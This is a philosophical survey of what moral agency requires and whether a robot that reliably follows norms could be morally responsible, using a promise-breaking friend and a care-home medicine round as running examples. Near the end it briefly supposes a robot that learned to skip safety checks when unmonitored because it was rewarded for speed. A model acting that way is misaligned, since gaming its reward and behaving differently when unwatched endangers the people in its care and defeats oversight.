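# Moral agency short of the ideal, and whether it is enough for responsibility

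## What full moral agency demands and what everyday blame presupposes

A moral agent is a being whose conduct can count as right or wrong and who may have to answer for it. Philosophers contrast moral agents with moral patients, beings that others can wrong whether or not they can do wrong themselves. A newborn is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, while a healthy adult is the standard example of an agent. Philosophers disagree about children, people who lack certain emotional capacities, some animals, companies and computer systems, and much of the disagreement is about how much a being needs before it can be morally responsible. Moral responsibility is different from duty, and it requires more than causing something. A toddler who knocks over a candle can cause a fire without being morally responsible for it. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Moral Responsibility*,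 to judge people responsible is roughly to credit them with certain powers and to see what they did as coming, in the right way, from the use of those powers. Philosophers disagree about which powers are required.

Nadia promises to help her friend Tom move flat on Saturday, and Tom turns down another offer of help because he is counting on her. She does not come, and he has to manage with the help of a neighbour he has never met. On Sunday he learns that she was awake, remembered the promise and preferred to stay in bed. Tom resents it, and most people would think he is right to. What must Nadia be like for his resentment to be fitting, and not merely understandable, like a driver's anger at a stalled car?

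### The demanding conditions

Accounts of full moral agency have demanding conditions for Nadia to meet. They tend to present these conditions as a set, but each has its own rationale, and some rationales are better than others.

One condition is phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. There is something it is like to be Nadia. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, surveyed the debate over whether machines could be moral agents and found two arguments for this requirement. The first is that moral judgement depends on feeling. An agent who never feels compassion, and never consciously grasps that something matters, will judge situations badly, and so might not see what Tom stood to lose. The second is that telling Nadia off makes sense because she can feel shame or remorse. *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*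 argues that praising or censuring a thing that is not conscious seems irrational, however sophisticated its computations.

In both arguments, consciousness matters for what it makes possible. If some being could judge well and take criticism properly without any experience, neither argument would apply to it, so defenders of the consciousness condition need a reason to think no such being is possible. Functionalists, who define moral agency by behaviour and reactions, point out that Tom has no access to Nadia's experience and goes by what she says and does. They infer that the observable features are all that moral agency involves. That inference seems too quick, because people often rely on things they cannot check, and blame may presuppose a conscious target even though nobody tests for consciousness before getting angry.

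Nadia must also have a mind that explains what she does. Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, sets out the traditional account of moral agency in five conditions:

- The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, and one of these is an "intending to act".
- The agent does something outwardly, moving its body in some way.
- The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
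- The behaviour has an effect in the world.
- The effect falls on a patient, a being that it can help or harm.

(A broken promise doesn't quite fit the list, since Nadia's offence is that she did not move her body.) The rationale is that we explain an action, unlike a sneeze, by its reasons as well as its causes, and we give those reasons by citing what the agent believed and wanted.

Johnson argues that moral agency takes more than beliefs and desires. For example, John believes certain things about Mary, wants to stop her, picks up a gun and shoots. Jack has the same beliefs and desires and a gun to hand, but does nothing. The difference is that John intends to act. Johnson traces this intending to John's freedom, which she admits is "somewhat mysterious" and takes to be non-deterministic. On this analysis, computer systems meet every condition for moral agency except the one about internal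 states, which they can never meet.

The argument is weakest at the word "never". Johnson concedes that some computer systems may be non-deterministic and says we have no way of knowing whether their non-determinism resembles the human kind. That supports agnosticism, but the paper concludes with a flat denial. The argument also assumes that responsibility requires undetermined choice. Compatibilists reject this because they think responsibility can exist in a fully determined world.

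Tom's complaint involves empathy because he minds that Nadia did not take his position into account. Working out that he would be stuck with the sofa takes cognitive empathy, and being moved by the thought takes affective empathy. The philosopher David Shoemaker makes empathy a condition of the kind of responsibility that goes with anger. According to Talbert's (2016) review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker requires that the agent be capable either of coming to see another person's concerns as possible reasons or of coming to feel what that person feels. Someone who takes Tom's trouble seriously without sharing his distress can therefore meet the condition.

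A still more demanding idea comes from Immanuel Kant, whom Johnson cites as the best-known source of the view that moral agents reason about their conduct and then choose it. For Kant, an autonomous agent does what is right because it is right. His example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price because cheating would be bad for business. The shopkeeper's conduct is right but has no moral worth. If Nadia had turned up only because she wanted to borrow the van next week, keeping her promise would have had no moral worth either. But autonomy can be a condition of blame only if it means a capacity that the agent may fail to use. Someone who breaks a promise in order to sleep in is not acting out of respect for morality, so if blame required autonomous acts, no wrongdoer would ever deserve blame.

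The remaining condition is control. *Empathic Control?* sets out the leading argument for requiring it, which is that blame is fair only if the person had a chance to avoid it. Most philosophers take that to mean some control over the deed. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza develop the most influential account of this control in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They do not require that Nadia could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt had argued against that requirement in 1969 with a famous case. Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to make him do it, but never has to step in because Jones does it on his own. Jones seems responsible even though he had no alternative.

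Jones has what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control, meaning that his act comes from his own reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process that actually produces the act, here ordinary deliberation. To test whether it responds to reasons, they ask how it would have handled different reasons if nobody had been standing by to interfere. Hypnosis fails the test because a hypnotised person would do the same thing whatever reasons there were.

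Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to be *moderately* responsive to reasons. This has two parts, which *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) names regular reasons-receptivity and weak reasons-reactivity. If the mechanism had to follow every sufficient reason, Nadia, who knew that she ought to get up and didn't, would escape blame because of the weakness Tom blames her for. But if it only had to respond to one possible reason, however odd, the standard would be met even by someone who would have come only if Tom had worn a green tie.

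Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and it must show an understandable pattern. If Nadia would count fifty pounds as reason enough to get up, she would also count a hundred, and some of the reasons she recognises must be moral ones. Reactivity is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises, and the requirement here is weak. The mechanism need only act on some sufficient reason to do otherwise in some possible situation. Alfred Mele thinks this requirement is too weak. He imagines an agoraphobic man who would leave his house if it were on fire but cannot bring himself to leave it for his daughter's wedding next door. Because he would leave in a fire, he has some reactivity, so the theory seems to make him responsible for missing the wedding.

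### A minimal alternative

At the other end of the range, Floridi and Sanders (2004) require none of this in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. Their moral agent must be *interactive*, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, *autonomous*, meaning that it can change state without a stimulus, and *adaptable*, meaning that it can change the rules by which its states change. An agent has these features relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of observable features that an observer chooses to describe. They define morality as a threshold on those observable features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if some action violates it. Animals, organisations and software can all qualify as moral agents without free will, emotions or mental states.

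Floridi and Sanders use "autonomy" in a sense that has little to do with Kant's, and Behdadi and Munthe rename the condition "independence" to avoid confusion. On Floridi and Sanders's view, a scheduling program that learned from its mistakes but still lost Tom's van booking could be a moral agent, and its action could be a bad one. They do not say that Tom should resent it, because they deliberately separate being a moral agent from being responsible. Much of their apparent disagreement with Johnson therefore disappears, since they ask what can be a source of moral good and evil, while Johnson asks what can act freely and answer for it. Dane Leigh Gogoshin has defended the bolder thesis that reliable conformity to moral norms is enough for responsibility too.

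### Resentment and the moral community

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture he gave to the British Academy in May 1962, begins with how much people care about the attitudes and intentions that others show them, rather than with a list of capacities. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way I would not resent the accident. Strawson called feelings such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, and he held that they respond to the quality of a person's will. Indignation is resentment on someone else's behalf, and guilt is its counterpart in the wrongdoer. All of these attitudes rest on a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill.

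Strawson then asked what makes resentment go away. Suppose Nadia had misread the date, or had spent the morning in hospital with her mother. Either plea shows that her absence was compatible with proper regard for Tom. He drops his resentment but still treats her as someone he can expect things of. Now suppose that Nadia is five years old, or was delusional at the time. These pleas change how Tom sees *her*, so he suspends the whole range of reactive attitudes toward her, for a time or for good. Gary Watson later gave the two kinds of plea their current names, excuses and exemptions.

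We tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards an exempt person. We see them as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". The attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude: "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". To the extent that we see someone this way, we do not see them as a morally responsible agent or a member of the moral community. Resentment is hostile, but it still treats the offender as a member. Tom's anger treats Nadia as one of those who make moral demands on each other and are subject to them. Strawson knew that the contrast was crude. He placed young children in between, and noted that we can take the objective attitude to normal adults too, as a refuge from "the strains of involvement".

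Strawson was responding to the fear that blame would be unjustified if determinism were true, that is, if past events and the laws of nature fixed everything that happens. He replied that we never exempt people because their behaviour was determined. We exempt them because something makes ordinary relationships with them impossible, and determinism could not show that everyone is in that position. So, unlike the demanding list, what Tom looks for in Nadia does not include Johnson's undetermined intending to act. It does not include Kantian motives either. But Strawson does say that we tend to exempt a person "wholly lacking" in moral sense, who is impervious to guilt and obligation. Everyday blame, even as he describes it, therefore presupposes some moral capacity, though he never specifies which.

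R. Jay Wallace argues in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) that to be accountable, a person must be able to grasp and apply moral reasons and to govern their own behaviour by them. Blame exposes people to sanctions, and he thinks this is unfair if they could not understand the demands they breached or could not act on them. Susan Wolf's story of JoJo, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the appeal of this view. An evil dictator raises his son JoJo to be like him. JoJo grows up to torture his subjects, does what he wants to do and wants to be that sort of person. Wolf doubts that we can fairly blame him, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

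Wallace's condition is close to Fischer and Ravizza's, but it describes powers of the person, while theirs describes the process behind a particular act. It also makes moral understanding central. It does not mention consciousness, and it leaves open whether an agent could grasp moral reasons without any experience.

### Three kinds of responsibility

People disagree about JoJo, and one explanation is that "responsible" covers several kinds of responsibility. Watson (1996) distinguished *attributability*, where an act reveals what a person values, from *accountability*, where others may make demands of a person and respond adversely when the person ignores them. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability between the two. His later book ties each kind to a quality of the agent and to a pair of emotions.

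| Kind | What it assesses | Typical responses | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character: lasting cares and commitments | Admiration, disdain | A character that the act expresses |
| Answerability | Judgement about what was worth doing | Approval, disapproval; pride and regret in the agent | The ability to weigh reasons for and against the alternatives |
| Accountability | Regard for other people | Gratitude, anger | The ability to take up others' concerns, through empathy |

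Tom might think less of Nadia because she is unreliable, which concerns attributability. He might ask why she stayed in bed instead of coming, which calls for her judgement about the two options and so concerns answerability. Or he might be angry that he counted for so little with her, which concerns accountability. In an ordinary adult the three usually occur together, but they can also occur separately. Shoemaker thinks an agent can be accountable for a passing whim that shows nothing about character, and attributability does not require that the agent understand morality at all. On this view, disdain for JoJo is appropriate whether or not anger is.

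Angela Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) replied in defence of a single kind of responsibility. Smith is one of the philosophers whom others call attributionists. They hold that others may hold a person to account for an act that reflects the person's evaluative judgements, even if that person had a difficult upbringing or has blind spots. For an attributionist, JoJo's cruelty is his own, and his victims may protest against it whether or not he could have come to see it as cruelty. So the two camps disagree about whether blame requires moral understanding, as well as about how many kinds of blame there are.

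The case for requiring understanding rests partly on fairness and partly on a view of what blame is for. Watson observed that a demand presumes someone who can understand it, and that blame therefore loses its point when the person blamed cannot grasp its moral content. Michael McKenna describes blame as a stage in a conversation. On Sunday evening Tom sends Nadia a message blaming her for leaving him on his own with a van and a sofa. Nadia's absence opens the conversation, Tom's message responds to it, and Nadia then gives her account, perhaps an apology. Coleen Macnamara doubts that blame is a demand. She takes it to call on the wrongdoer to recognise the moral significance of what she did, which Nadia would do by feeling guilt or remorse. Writers often use "uptake" for the response that blame is meant to produce, which is understanding the wrong, feeling guilty about it and making amends.

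Talbert questions how far blame depends on uptake. We remain angry with a committed Mafioso whom we do not expect to listen, and with people who have died. Shoemaker can answer that the Mafioso has a dormant capacity for empathy. The dead no longer have even that, and the natural reply is that they need only have been able to understand when they did the wrong. That reply seems reasonable, but it gives up the simple claim that blame is pointless without a listener. Talbert also suggests that some anger is merely a response to unjustified cruelty from another intelligent being, with no hope of a conversation, and that this anger is blame too. If he is right, one form of blame requires the capacity for uptake, but blame in general does not.

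### Being responsible and being held responsible

Tom can be wrong about Nadia. Perhaps she was in hospital, and he sent his message before he found out. Whether she is responsible is a fact about her and what she did, whereas holding her responsible is something Tom does. *Holding others responsible* distinguishes two forms of the latter: regarding someone as a responsible agent at all, and holding them responsible for particular conduct. Conversely, if Tom let Nadia down when she moved last year and never apologised, many philosophers would say that she is blameworthy but that he lacks the standing to blame her.

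Strawson's approach makes the gap hard to explain. On Watson's reading, the practice of holding people responsible does not rest on their being responsible; the idea of being responsible comes from the practice. Strawson said that the general framework of attitudes involved in this practice neither calls for nor permits an external justification, though he allowed for criticism within it. Fischer and Ravizza objected that a whole community can be wrong about who is responsible. Shoemaker (2017) reports their examples of a world that does not hold women responsible and one that does hold people with profound intellectual disabilities responsible. Wallace tries to accommodate both views. He holds that facts about responsibility depend on our practices, but that those practices include a commitment to fairness, and by that standard the communities in these examples are mistaken. Zimmerman (2016),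 in *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, denies that responsibility requires a moral community at all.

On an older view, whom we should hold responsible depends only on what good it does. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that the responsible person is the one on whom punishment or reward can work as a motive. This standard is very low, since anything that learns from reward and punishment meets it. Strawson objected that this view leaves out the attitudes that blame expresses. Tom's resentment may improve Nadia's attendance, but he does not resent her in order to improve it.

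### Two senses of "sufficient"

The question of whether some lesser kind of agency is sufficient for responsibility can mean two things. In the logical sense, a condition is sufficient if meeting it guarantees the result. Floridi and Sanders, for example, offer their three features as guidelines for agenthood and add no requirement about minds. In the everyday sense, an amount is sufficient if it is enough for the purpose, even though more would be better. Eyesight can be good enough for driving without being perfect, but good eyesight does not guarantee a licence, because there is also a test to pass.

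A being whose grasp of moral reasons falls short of the ideal for an adult may still understand them well enough to keep promises and understand complaints. This doesn't establish that it is responsible, since responsibility may also require something else, such as consciousness. But showing that a being falls short of the ideal doesn't show that it lacks what responsibility requires. Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard, for example, doesn't require the ideal. They chose it partly so that weak-willed people, who see what they ought to do and fail to do it, would still count as responsible.

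The answer also depends on the kind of responsibility, because a capacity that is good enough for disdain may not be good enough for anger. Nor does "good enough" make sense for every condition. It makes sense for reasons-responsiveness and empathy, which come in degrees, though whether responsibility itself then comes in degrees is a separate question. Consciousness fits this pattern badly. If blame requires that there be something it is like to be the agent, an agent with no experience cannot make up for that by keeping its promises more reliably than Nadia.

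## The rule-abiding robot: the argument that conforming to norms is enough

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Dane Leigh Gogoshin (2021) argues that a robot would be morally responsible, and would belong to the moral community, if it could reliably follow the moral rules of the society in which it works. On this view, the robot need not be conscious, form intentions or feel empathy, because our practices of praise and blame require only reliable conformity from people.

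Gogoshin expects care robots to be an early example. Suppose two care homes have the same rule that whoever does the medicine round must check each resident's wristband against the chart before handing over any tablets. An orderly called Marek does the round in one home, and a robot does it in the other. Both have made the check thousands of times. One evening each of them skips it and gives a resident someone else's tablets, and in both cases the resident faints and breaks a hip. Most people would want to know more before deciding how much to blame Marek, but they would not doubt that he is the sort of being who can be to blame. The question is whether the robot is too.

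### The argument step by step

Gogoshin's case for saying yes has this structure:

1. To be a morally responsible agent is to be a fitting target of our responsibility practices, so those practices are evidence of what responsible agency requires.
2. Through these practices, people can assess only behaviour, and they can directly influence only behaviour.
3. So the agency that the practices reflect and cultivate is the capacity to behave reliably in line with the norms of one's society.
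4. Morality, at its most basic, is the observance of rules that make social life possible, and an agent can observe rules whatever its motives.
5. A rule-abiding robot would have the capacity to conform reliably.
6. So the robot would be morally responsible.
7. The moral community is the community of morally responsible agents.
8. So the robot would be a member of it.

The method is Strawson's, but the claim about behaviour is Gogoshin's own, and most of the paper defends it.

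One half of that claim is about assessment. Nobody can observe another person's reasons for acting. People mostly ask for reasons when something has gone wrong, and the answers are unreliable because we are good at finding respectable explanations for what we have already done. When someone does the right thing, others tend to assume a good motive, so they praise the man who is helpful only because bystanders are watching. Both praise and silence signal approval, and so reinforce conduct that fits the norms, whatever produced it.

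The other half is about influence. Gogoshin's example is close to Nadia's case. A man has promised to help a friend move, but he stays at a sports bar to see the end of the match, and the friend finds out and resents him. The resentment gives the man some new reasons, for instance a reason to apologise. But it is not what made breaking the promise wrong, because that would have been wrong if the friend had never found out. Nor does it teach him that promises matter, which a grown man knows already. What it adds, according to Gogoshin, is a sting, and the wish to avoid the sting is a prudential reason to behave better next time. To respond to it, he need only care what other people think of him. Gogoshin therefore describes blame as a form of conditioning and says that "we are programming one another" by means of it. (Victoria McGeer, by contrast, thinks that blame supports and develops a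 sensitivity to moral reasons.)

Gogoshin bases the minimal view of morality on a different essay by Strawson, *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*. There Strawson suggested that we might begin by treating morality as "a kind of public convenience", a set of rules whose observance is a condition of everything that matters but does not matter in itself. Gogoshin notes that Strawson thought this conception inadequate but saw considerable merit in it.

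To the objection that a robot keeps the rules only because its designers made it do so, Gogoshin replies that people, too, keep many rules because of how others trained them, and that this programming is weak enough that they can still change course. A sufficiently complex robot might be able to do so too. Susan Wolf has also argued that someone incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for acting kindly, so being bound to act well does not rule out responsibility.

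Gogoshin does not claim that anyone has built such a robot, and leaves it to others to settle whether engineers can turn moral norms into something a machine can apply. Membership in the moral community also would not give the robot the rights that a being might have because it is sentient or a person. Gogoshin places moral agency on a spectrum with moral autonomy, in roughly Kant's sense, at the top. The robot is far from the top, but on this view responsibility begins lower down. Anyone who dislikes the result can add a further condition for membership, such as sentience. Gogoshin warns against stricter requirements for responsibility itself, because many people who now belong to the moral community would fail to meet them. Whether that is true depends on how far ordinary adults fall short of moral autonomy, which is an empirical question. *Robots as Ideal Moral Agents per the Moral Responsibility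 System* (Gogoshin, 2020) had gone further, arguing that such robots would be ideal agents by the standards of our practices.

### Competence and appearance

Mark Coeckelbergh and John Danaher also start from the fact that we cannot look into one another's minds, but they draw different conclusions. Coeckelbergh's *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009) focuses on how robots appear to people and affect them. People ascribe responsibility to one another on the basis of appearance and performance, and Coeckelbergh calls this responsibility "virtual" because it does not depend on what is going on inside the person held responsible. He thinks people should ascribe responsibility to robots on the same basis.

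Danaher's *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* defends ethical behaviourism, the view that a robot can have significant moral status if it performs in roughly the same way as other beings that have that status. If we think a dog matters because it can suffer, and its behaviour is our only evidence that it suffers, then a robot that behaves in the same way has the same claim on us. This is primarily a theory of what we owe to robots, whereas Gogoshin asks what we can hold them responsible for.

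Gogoshin shares the premise about other minds but rejects Danaher's advice, partly because it can be exploited. A machine that imitated pain could lure a kind person into danger. Gogoshin's method also differs. Coeckelbergh and Danaher infer that because robots can elicit our practices, they are fitting targets of them. Gogoshin asks what competence the practices are sensitive to, and then whether a robot could have it.

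Suppose a care home has two robots. One has a friendly face and a warm voice but often skips the wristband check, and the other looks like a metal cabinet on wheels but never skips it. On Coeckelbergh's view, the friendly robot is the better candidate for responsibility, while on Gogoshin's it is the reliable one. Gogoshin's view seems better, since a friendly manner does not make people responsible either.

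But attending to competence does not settle whether behaviour matters in itself or only as evidence of something else. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) raises this problem for Danaher, arguing that his theory is strongest if it treats moral status as the best explanation of how a being behaves. Other evidence then counts too, including what we know about how a robot is built and how that compares with human biology. Gogoshin faces a similar choice. If Marek's long record of checking wristbands matters because it is a sign that he understands why wristbands are important, the robot's equally long record may be a sign of something else.

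### What a robot could not give back

Gogoshin raises the obvious objection that blaming a robot has no point. Even if a robot had caused a mass killing, we would probably see no purpose in blaming or punishing it, and would look for the humans behind it. This is awkward for a theory that bases its criteria for responsibility on how people blame.

Gogoshin's first reply relies on the distinction between being responsible and being held responsible, which Angela Smith also stresses. On this view, a robot could be responsible even if it were never appropriate to blame it. The distinction is too weak to support this. When we think it wrong to blame a culpable person, the reason is usually something about the blamer or the occasion. If Tom has no standing to reproach Nadia, for example, someone else may still have it. If nobody could ever appropriately blame the robot for anything, it is hard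 to see how it could be a fitting target of our practices of holding one another responsible, which is what responsibility was supposed to consist in.

The other reply does not defend the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did. Gogoshin thinks we blame people partly because we mistakenly believe they could have done otherwise. The remaining reason to blame people is the good it does. If the manager tells Marek off, he may be more careful tomorrow. Engineers could build a robot that learns from people's negative reactions, so telling it off could have the same effect. The robot might even do more than a human could to repair the harm, since people could send it to do dangerous work.

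In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Altehenger and Menges list the functions of blame and ask which of them it can still serve when the target is a machine. They set retribution aside, both because they see nothing good in making the guilty suffer and because blame probably cannot harm a system without experiences. They argue that blame can still change future behaviour if the system can learn from it. They even see an advantage over blaming humans, since a well-designed machine would not be weak-willed or try to shift the blame to others. Blame can also start a conversation about what went wrong, register a protest and signal the blamer's values.

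However, blaming the robot can still serve as conversation, protest and signalling only because these functions do not depend on what the target is like. Altehenger and Menges compare blaming a self-driving car with blaming American slaveholders, who are long dead and cannot answer. Such blame helps the living to work out their views and show them to one another. Similarly, staff who condemn the robot's omission can reassure the residents that their safety matters. But this would work equally well if the robot had no agency, so it is no evidence that the robot is responsible. Altehenger and Menges accept this, since they distinguish whether it makes sense to blame a system from whether the system is blameworthy.

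A fifth function, managing relationships, does depend on the target. T. M. Scanlon holds that to blame people is to recognize that they have impaired a relationship and to adjust one's attitudes accordingly. On his account, an agent can be party to a relationship if it can make decisions and conform to the relationship's standards regularly and not by accident. This comes close to Gogoshin's test. The manager might take the robot off the medicine round for the same reason she might take Marek off it. But she would also stop using a thermometer that gave wrong readings. If she is blaming the robot but not the thermometer, the difference must be that the robot can make decisions, since a good thermometer is reliable too.

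Gogoshin takes a harder objection from Dina Babushkina's paper *Robots to Blame* (2020). The objection is that foreseeable robots lack the "psychological machinery" for being held to account. They cannot be hurt by condemnation or feel guilty, and nobody can forgive them. Blame would have no effect on them, leaving what Gogoshin calls a blame vacuum, which people would be tempted to fill with a human scapegoat. Danaher had earlier described a related "retribution gap", in which people want to see someone punished but there is no suitable target. Gogoshin dismisses the wish for revenge as morally suspect but does not dismiss the need for guilt and forgiveness.

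A robot could go through the motions of apology, compensation and reform, and a convincing performance might satisfy some people, though Gogoshin doubts that it would satisfy most. Gogoshin's main answer is that we already have this problem with people. We often fail to get remorse or amends from those struggling with addiction, mental disorder, poverty or isolation, and we still regard them as members of the moral community. Gogoshin argues that they and their victims need *alternative accountability structures*, social institutions that take responsibility where an individual cannot. These institutions would help wrongdoers to meet the obligations their wrongs create, or meet those obligations for them, and would help them to become more competent moral agents. They would also give victims somewhere to turn, and they could step in when a robot does harm. Gogoshin points out that scapegoating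 already happens wherever many people and machines contribute to an outcome, but concedes that the blame vacuum would cause serious trouble unless society had first agreed, legitimately and with the risks in view, which jobs robots should do.

In the care homes, such an institution might pay for both hip operations, apologise to both residents, retrain Marek and repair the robot. This sounds worth having, but it does not show that the robot is responsible. When parents pay for a window that their four-year-old has broken, we do not conclude that the child was responsible for breaking it. The comparison with people in difficulty is also weaker than it looks. A man with an addiction may feel terrible about the money he stole and need help with amends because he cannot pay it back, whereas the robot cannot see that it has anything to make amends for. When a person lacks that capacity, many of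 us take it as a reason to exempt them.

### Does blame attend only to behaviour?

The claim that we assess only behaviour is hard to reconcile with excuses. Suppose Marek skipped the check because he wanted to get to his break. Now suppose instead that he skipped it to help a choking resident across the corridor, or because a colleague had told him, falsely, that she had already done it. His omission is the same in all three cases, but in the last two he has an excuse, as Nadia would have had if she had been at the hospital. Gogoshin allows that we ask wrongdoers about their motives, but says the answers mostly affect the punishment we choose, not our initial appraisal. That understates what an excuse does. If we learned that Marek had been saving a choking resident, we would take back our blame, not just punish him less.

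Experiments that Fiery Cushman published in 2008 support this. In one story, a woman in a sculpture class welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the weld would do so, and whether it did. Readers' judgements of how wrong her action was depended mainly on what she wanted and believed. Their judgements of how much blame or punishment she deserved depended on these things too, but also on whether she had caused any harm.

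Gogoshin's argument works better for praise than for blame. Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro (2020), in *A Theory of Moral Praise*, conclude from recent psychological research that intention, causation and the size of the outcome all influence blame more than praise. David Faraci and a colleague found a similar pattern in studies of moral ignorance described on OUPblog. Participants thought that JoJo's warped upbringing made him slightly less blameworthy for his cruelty. But they did not think that Huckleberry Finn's moral ignorance made him any less praiseworthy for helping Jim escape from slavery, even though he believed he was doing wrong. We may well praise people for doing the right thing without looking closely at why they did it. Marek and the robot are both candidates for blame, though, so the results about praise do not help much here.

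Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, cites further evidence for the opposite view. In experiments beginning with work by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in 2005, participants held a particular person responsible for a vicious act even when they believed that earlier causes had determined it. Gogoshin takes this to show that something other than control drives our judgements. That may be right, but the results concern control, not motive, and calling an act vicious already implies something about the motive behind it. If Marek had swapped the tablets out of malice, people might well blame him without caring whether his malice had causes, but they would still care very much that he acted out of malice.

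Our poor evidence about motives also does not show that they are irrelevant. An exam tests understanding, even though the examiner sees only what candidates write. A candidate who copies a neighbour's answers may get full marks, but the examiner withdraws them if she finds out. Blame works in the same way. If a message turned up in which Marek told a friend that he had skipped the check because he hoped the resident would fall, everyone who had thought he was careless would change their mind. They had treated his behaviour as evidence of how he regarded the resident, not as what they blamed him for.

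The point about influence has a similar gap. Even if Gogoshin is right that blame can directly change only what people do, this limits what we can achieve by blaming someone. It doesn't tell us what has to be true of someone for blame to be fitting. A driving test may do nothing to improve a learner's eyesight, but a learner who cannot see should still fail. Gogoshin wants to infer the conditions of responsibility from both what our responsibility practices assess and what they cultivate, but the two could differ.

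Appealing to the minimal conception of morality does not show that conforming to norms is enough for responsibility. Traffic lights very reliably follow rules on which social life depends, and nobody holds them responsible for anything. Gogoshin would say that traffic lights are not autonomous, even in the engineer's modest sense of working without direct human control. In that case the argument relies partly on autonomy, and we need to know why a reliable rule-follower becomes responsible when it also operates independently.

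The minimal conception also leaves out something that many people value in good conduct. Ayars (2026), in *The Worth of Moral Worth*, argues that when someone prevents suffering and their act has moral worth, the badness of the suffering is their reason for preventing it, and not merely a cause. On an ordinary evening, Marek checks the wristband because the wrong tablets could hurt the resident. The same danger explains why the robot checks, but only because the designers had it in mind when they built the machine. Gogoshin agrees that acting for the moral reason is valuable, but places it higher on the spectrum than responsibility requires. Ayars's account therefore does not refute the argument, but if we praise Marek partly because the danger moves him, then he and the robot do not deserve the same praise for the same check.

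### The problem of the habitual wrongdoer

Suppose now that Marek has skipped the check not once but on most evenings for two years. By common sense, this makes things worse. Gogoshin's test seems to imply the opposite. On this test, people are responsible because they have the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms, and Gogoshin adds that adults who consistently break those norms lack this capacity, although others treat them as responsible. So Marek would be to blame the first few times he skipped the check, but would gradually stop being to blame as it became a habit.

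Gogoshin could reply that the capacity to follow norms is general. Marek turns up on time, does not steal from the residents and speaks to them kindly, so one bad habit does not show that he lacks it. This reply works for Marek but not for the career swindler, whose whole working life consists of breaking moral norms. It is odd to exempt the swindler from responsibility for that reason, since a good swindler has to understand the norms of honesty very well and can follow them perfectly for months while gaining a victim's trust.

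A better reply would separate having a capacity from using it. The swindler can keep the rules but chooses not to, and we can tell because he keeps them whenever it benefits him. Marek always checks wristbands when an inspector is in the building. But if we judge agents by how they would behave under different incentives, we are testing which reasons they respond to, and not just whether they behave reliably. This is much like Fischer and Ravizza's test, which requires some of those reasons to be moral ones, and it is much less clear that the robot could meet that requirement.

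The table applies the main criteria to the two original omissions.

| Criterion | Marek | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable conformity (Gogoshin) | Responsible, since one lapse leaves the capacity intact | Responsible, for the same reason |
| Appearance and performance (Coeckelbergh) | Responsible | Depends on how it strikes staff and residents |
| Quality of will (Strawson) | Blameworthy if he skipped the check to get to his break, not if he was saving someone from choking | Blameworthy only if its omission can express disregard for the resident |
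| Guidance control (Fischer and Ravizza) | Responsible if his deliberation responds to reasons, some of them moral | Not responsible if it responds only to programmed cues |
| Grasp of moral reasons (Wallace) | Responsible if he understands why the check matters and can act on it | Not responsible, since it follows the rule without grasping its point |
| Uptake (Macnamara) | Can feel guilt and make amends | Can compensate and change, but not feel guilt |
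| Being open to reward and punishment (Schlick) | Responsible | Responsible only if its designers made it learn from them |
| Basic desert | Disputed even for humans | Ruled out, if desert requires understanding what one did |

The robot and Marek get the same verdict on Gogoshin's criterion because it does not matter there why either of them skipped the check. Marek might have been in a hurry, dealing with an emergency or acting out of malice. The robot might have had a faulty scanner, or it might have learned to drop the check when no one was monitoring it because its designers rewarded it for finishing rounds quickly. A robot with the faulty scanner and one with the learned shortcut would have the same record so far but need very different remedies. The faulty scanner is like an excuse, in that it leaves the rest of the robot's conduct as trustworthy as before. The learned shortcut is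 closer to a fault of character, if a machine can have one.

### From conformity to susceptibility

Gogoshin's later work no longer treats AI systems as responsible. In the 2024 paper, Gogoshin assumes that they cannot be responsible in the basic-desert sense, meaning they cannot deserve blame or praise simply for what they did. This is not much of a change, because Gogoshin did not endorse that kind of responsibility for anyone in the 2021 paper. But Gogoshin now also assumes that AI systems are not responsible in the sense that depends on other people taking up attitudes of blame or praise in response to what an agent does or to its quality of will. This is very close to the sense in which Gogoshin said in 2021 that robots could be responsible.

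Gogoshin assumes these without arguing for them, and at least one is contestable. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that the behaviour of AI systems can manifest quality of will and that such systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. They draw on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who explain quality of will in terms of desire. On this approach, the robot that learned to cut corners might show too little regard for the residents' safety, provided that its goals count as desires, but a robot with a faulty scanner would not.

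The argument of the 2024 paper doesn't require machines to be responsible, because it is an argument against blame itself. Gogoshin argues that blame often gives people a prudential motive in place of a moral one, and that it can entrench unjust norms and fall hardest on people who have the fewest means of making amends. On this view, we should want responsible behaviour and the repair of harm, and there may be better ways to get them. Gogoshin's main illustration comes from the philosopher Bruce Waller. By Waller's account, Toyota once fired assembly-line workers for their mistakes, so workers hid small problems until they became big ones. The company then began to treat mistakes as signs of faults in the system and to value the workers who reported them, and the quality of its cars improved greatly. Waller says that errors in air traffic control also fell sharply after a similar change.

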